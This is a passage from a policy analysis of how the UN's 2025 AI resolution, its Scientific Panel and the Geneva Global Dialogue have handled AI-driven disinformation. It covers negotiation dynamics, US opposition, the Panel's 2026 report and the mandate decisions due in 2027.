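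The co-facilitators could not take American support for a UN text on AI for granted either. On the morning the Assembly adopted the resolution, the United States forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, but let the AI resolution pass without a vote. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that, a month later, American officials rejected collective oversight of AI, while the State Department said it favoured approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

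A delegate who wanted consensus would therefore have had good reason not to propose the word "disinformation". But the United States took these positions at home or on other UN business. The co-facilitators' letters, CADE's account of the drafts and the UN's summary of the adoption meeting record no American objection to such language in this negotiation. The timing also weakens the theory somewhat, because the co-facilitators held their first consultation three days before Trump took office and had left the subject out by the end of February. If American views had an effect, it was probably to discourage others from raising the subject, which is difficult to prove.

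A reference to disinformation could have caused trouble with free-speech groups as well as with the United States. The term has no agreed definition, so wording that satisfied the EU might have alarmed these groups once other states began to amend it. The signatories of the April letter already feared that the zero draft could "further legitimize repressive digital practices", and they did not want the Dialogue to become a place where states negotiated rules for AI. It would have been odd for them to ask the same governments to start discussing which speech is false. This may be why organisations that know the subject well asked for human rights language instead, although none of them gave this reason.

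Lack of demand is the explanation with the most direct support. Detailed provisions on capacity-building entered the text after a large bloc had withheld its support. ICC asked for intellectual property to be included and it was still left out, so asking was not enough. In their public statements, the main blocs and the most active civil society groups did not ask for disinformation to be included, even though it had ranked first in the Advisory Body's survey of experts a year earlier. Those experts gave their own opinions and had no seat in the negotiation.

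Lack of demand does not explain why governments that worry about disinformation at home did not press for information integrity in New York. Part of the reason is probably that the Compact already contained promises on the subject, and governments may also have feared an American objection. The best place to look for a government that tried would be the edits that delegations proposed to Rev 1, which the co-facilitators used to prepare Rev 2.

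## What the Panel and the Dialogue can do about disinformation, and what they have done

The 2025 resolution's wording on AI's "risks and impacts" is broad enough to cover disinformation, and the Panel can decide how to treat it. Under operative paragraph 1(a), the Panel may write thematic briefs, which are short reports on single subjects, "as it deems necessary", so it could publish one on election deepfakes without asking permission.

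The Dialogue's mandate is similarly broad. In paragraph 4, the Assembly introduced the seven topics with the word "including", so the list is not exhaustive. Disinformation fits fairly well under AI's social implications, and under human rights, since voters have a right to receive information. Under paragraph 7, two Co-Chairs choose each Dialogue's main topics. A delegation that wanted to exclude disinformation would have only a weak argument from the opening of paragraph 4, which ties the discussions to sustainable development and digital divides, because the list that follows includes human rights.

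The preamble adds a little support by recalling the Compact and resolution 78/265, which contain the earlier language on information integrity and watermarking. Neither reference assigns a task. The Assembly cited the Compact for its decision to create the two institutions, and listed 78/265 by number among five earlier resolutions. A Co-Chair who put deepfakes on the agenda could still cite both texts to show that governments, including the United States, had already agreed to language on the subject.

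### The limits of the mandate

The Panel may only synthesise existing research, and its annual report must be "non-prescriptive". Its members could report how well labels work against forged videos, but could not tell governments to require labels. They also could not investigate who made the fake broadcast about Catherine Connolly. If platforms refuse to share data with researchers, the Panel will have less published work to assess, and it has no power to demand access.

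The exclusion of AI "for military purposes" is harder to apply. The Panel can study a contractor who runs fake accounts for a foreign ministry, but not an army unit that uses the same software to demoralise enemy troops. It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies if that unit targets voters in a country at peace, because the Assembly did not define a military purpose. Researchers also often cannot tell who is behind a campaign. The Panel can avoid most of the difficulty by describing techniques without attributing them to a state, but it would then have less to say about foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), where the actor matters.

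The Dialogue's main weakness is that the resolution doesn't name disinformation as a topic, so whether it is discussed depends on the Co-Chairs. The President of the General Assembly appoints new Co-Chairs for each meeting, and they may leave disinformation out without explaining why.

### The experts and the vote

The Secretary-General's office held an open call for Panel candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel*, the call listed "misinformation & disinformation" among the examples of expertise sought in applied AI. This did not change the Panel's mandate, but it shows that UN officials thought the Panel would need such expertise.

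More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel, and 40 were chosen. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-founded the news site Rappler, is the only member whose biography in the United Nations' *Panel Members* mentions information integrity. Others work on related subjects. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, for example, advises on media literacy, according to Lennon's *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*. Most members are computer scientists or engineers.

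Ressa holds one of the Panel's 40 seats, but she has more influence than an ordinary member because she is also co-chair. The members elected her and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs at the Panel's first meeting, on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The *FAQ*'s examples of topics the Panel might address closely follow paragraph 4 and do not include disinformation.

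The appointments also ended the consensus of August 2025. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that the United States had asked for the vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach" and argued that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". This was an objection to the UN's role in AI as a whole, and would have applied whatever the Panel studied.

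### The Panel's first report

The Panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026, four months after it first met. The report gives disinformation far more space than the Advisory Body had. One of the eight main findings is that AI "can erode the shared reality", and one of the seven chapters on particular fields covers human rights, information and democracy.

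The Panel's members wrote that the scale of AI-facilitated disinformation "is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem" and harming civic participation and democracy. The Advisory Body's sentence on democratic institutions was about as blunt, but the Panel also explained how the damage might occur. People may gradually lose their shared ability to tell truth from falsehood, which the Panel called epistemic erosion. Deepfakes also produce a "liar's dividend", because a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. AI can also manufacture "synthetic consensus", the appearance of broad public agreement where none exists.

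Synthetic consensus can deceive people without any false statements. For example, ten thousand automated accounts could each post a reasonable opinion about a tax, making it seem that ten thousand people held it. A deepfake detector would be of little use against such a campaign. The Panel warned that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, could run these campaigns continuously, infiltrating online communities and coordinating with one another.

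The report's best evidence concerns persuasion. In the research the Panel reviewed, post-training (adjusting a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion to be likely misinformation, yet these claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. Developers who train a model to persuade may therefore make it less accurate without intending to.

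The members also addressed unintentional errors. They explained that a language model learns to transform sentences in ways that keep them fluent, and that many of these changes, such as replacing one person's name with another's, make a true sentence false. This accounts for errors such as the chatbot's wrong closing time for the polls.

The United Nations report is less consistent on elections. In one passage the Panel referred to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". A later text box is more careful. Researchers had found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and someone had used cloned recordings of a head of state's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary. Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled a presidential election, but the role of platforms in that case was disputed, and according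 to the box, some experts reject the link between such cases and AI. In its list of evidence gaps, the Panel conceded that the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood". The cautious version is better supported, because a count of deepfakes doesn't show that they changed a result.

The Panel came close to prescribing policy too. It called a move from content moderation to "system architecture" the most urgent change needed in governance, meaning that regulators should look at how companies target, amplify and design persuasive material instead of judging individual posts. This is more promising than the rapid removal of divisive content that the Advisory Body proposed in a text box, but it is plainly advice, despite the Panel's commitment to remain non-prescriptive.

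The members cited the military exclusion to explain why they had left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks, but they did not apply it to influence operations. They discussed automated propaganda without asking whether an army or a civilian agency might run it.

The Panel's list of planned thematic briefs does not include disinformation. The members named AI and the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and several sectors, including space, courts and financial markets. The list is expressly open, so they could still add a brief on disinformation.

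### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Before the meeting, the United Nations combined the seven topics in paragraph 4 into four proposed clusters: AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and interoperable systems, and human rights. None of the cluster headings or descriptions mentions disinformation or information integrity. According to the programme reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the high-level sessions were about "harnessing the benefits of AI for all".

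A side event on the second day, "Information Integrity in the Age of AI", addressed disinformation. An attendee described it in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*. Side events let organisations raise subjects that are missing from the main agenda, but governments do not have to attend or respond. The Panel also presented its report on the opening morning, so delegates had access to its findings on disinformation.

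Civil society groups were more direct than they had been during the 2025 negotiation. In their joint account of the Geneva meeting, they called for a working group of governments, companies and other organisations on content authenticity and information integrity, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They also wanted content verification systems to put privacy ahead of surveillance. A provenance record that proves a video is genuine could also reveal who filmed it, which would be dangerous for someone recording police violence. The groups hoped the Co-Chairs would recognise their points in the official summary, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

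The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found emerging agreement. Delegates broadly agreed on AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, human rights, and international cooperation. None of the four mentions disinformation. Delegates may have discussed it without reaching agreement, or the Co-Chairs may have treated it as part of human rights or of AI's social implications.

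The third area singles out one subject, the protection of children from AI-related harms. The 2025 resolution mentions neither children nor disinformation, yet the Panel has planned a brief on child safety, and the Co-Chairs recorded the subject as a point of agreement. Evidently, both institutions can take up a topic that the resolution doesn't name if enough people want to discuss it. Few governments object to protecting children, but disinformation divides them much more. This suggests that adding the word "disinformation" to the resolution would help less than finding a group of states willing to press for the issue.

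The summary has less political weight because governments did not negotiate it, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out.

### Whether to name the subject

The best reason for naming disinformation in the mandate is that it crosses borders. A company in one country can run fake accounts on a platform based in a second to influence voters in a third. United Nations University's *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) argues that national regulation alone cannot deal with this, and that the UN should build standards, bring coalitions together and make information integrity part of existing policy work. It also proposes a model protocol for giving researchers access to platform data while protecting privacy. The Dialogue would be a reasonable place to discuss this. But the brief does not call for changing the 2025 resolution, and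 it rejects a broad UN regime for policing "truth" as undesirable and unrealistic.

Supporters of the Dialogue also stress that it is the only AI forum open to every country. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, wrote that it gives an equal footing to more than 100 countries that had largely been left out of processes led by the G7, the OECD and similar groups. Global Partners Digital makes much the same point. They were defending the forum as a whole, so it is an inference that disinformation should be a named topic there. The inference is fair, because a small country whose election is flooded with deepfakes has little influence over the companies whose tools produced them. However, the General Assembly is also open to every member state, and it asked for a report on disinformation in 2021. A universal forum for AI is most useful for the parts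 of the problem that depend on the technology, such as common provenance standards.

Opponents fear that governments or UN officials would use a named mandate as cover for censorship. The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*, an opinion piece about the Panel's report, accuses the UN of using "information integrity" to promote its own narratives and dismiss others as misinformation. The accusation does not fit the report very well, since the Panel mostly discussed how systems spread and personalise content and did not rule on contested political claims. The United Nations also states that its officials do not review or approve the Panel's findings.

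The fear is more reasonable when it concerns governments, given the pretexts for targeting journalists that Guterres described in 2023. Wording that limits the topic to provenance, access to data and the design of AI systems could reduce this danger. It would not remove it, because a ministry that controls which posts an algorithm recommends can keep a newspaper's posts from reaching readers without deleting them.

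A more practical objection is that the Panel could easily repeat work the UN already does, although this objection comes from how the UN divides its work and not from a named critic. The information integrity team in United Nations Global Communications already publishes briefs on the subject. In April 2026, UN officials published another on AI in advertising, in which they warned that advertising money supports online material regardless of its accuracy (UN News, 2026). But a communications department also has to defend the UN's reputation, so an independent assessment of the research would still be useful, particularly to readers who suspect the UN of promoting its own narratives.

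The last objection is that the Panel and the Dialogue would lose their broad support if their mandate mentioned disinformation. No government has publicly made this argument, but American hostility to such language makes it plausible. The February vote weakens the objection somewhat, since the United States opposed the appointments even though the mandate did not mention disinformation. The 117 votes in favour suggest that the Panel can survive American opposition. Still, the Group of 77 and China regretted that a vote was held at all, and a dispute over speech could divide states that had agreed on everything else.

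On balance, the Panel does not need a mandate that names disinformation, because its members have already covered the subject at length. The case for such a mandate is stronger for the Dialogue, whose Co-Chairs gave disinformation no formal session. But a session on provenance or researchers' access to data would achieve most of what the mandate's supporters want, and the next Co-Chairs could decide on their own to hold one.

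### The decisions due in 2027

Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea will now make that choice. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations (2026) announced that the Panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. That report will show whether disinformation remains prominent when the members have had more than four months to work.

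Williams and Cha's second task, which may matter more, is to hold consultations under paragraph 8 in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. They are to take account of the Dialogues' summaries and of contributions from other participants. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested using the months before the New York meeting to consolidate areas of agreement. This is sensible, but it favours subjects on which the Geneva Co-Chairs had already found agreement, and they did not name disinformation among them. Those who want disinformation included can still bring it in through the civil society proposal for a working group, or by arguing that it belongs under human rights. A single determined government may be able to keep it out, since the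 consultations are meant to reach agreement.

The common understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide then whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments could use the review to add disinformation to the mandate, but that would reopen the whole text. A state that disliked the Panel's first report could then propose narrowing the phrase "risks and impacts", which allowed the Panel's members to write about disinformation.
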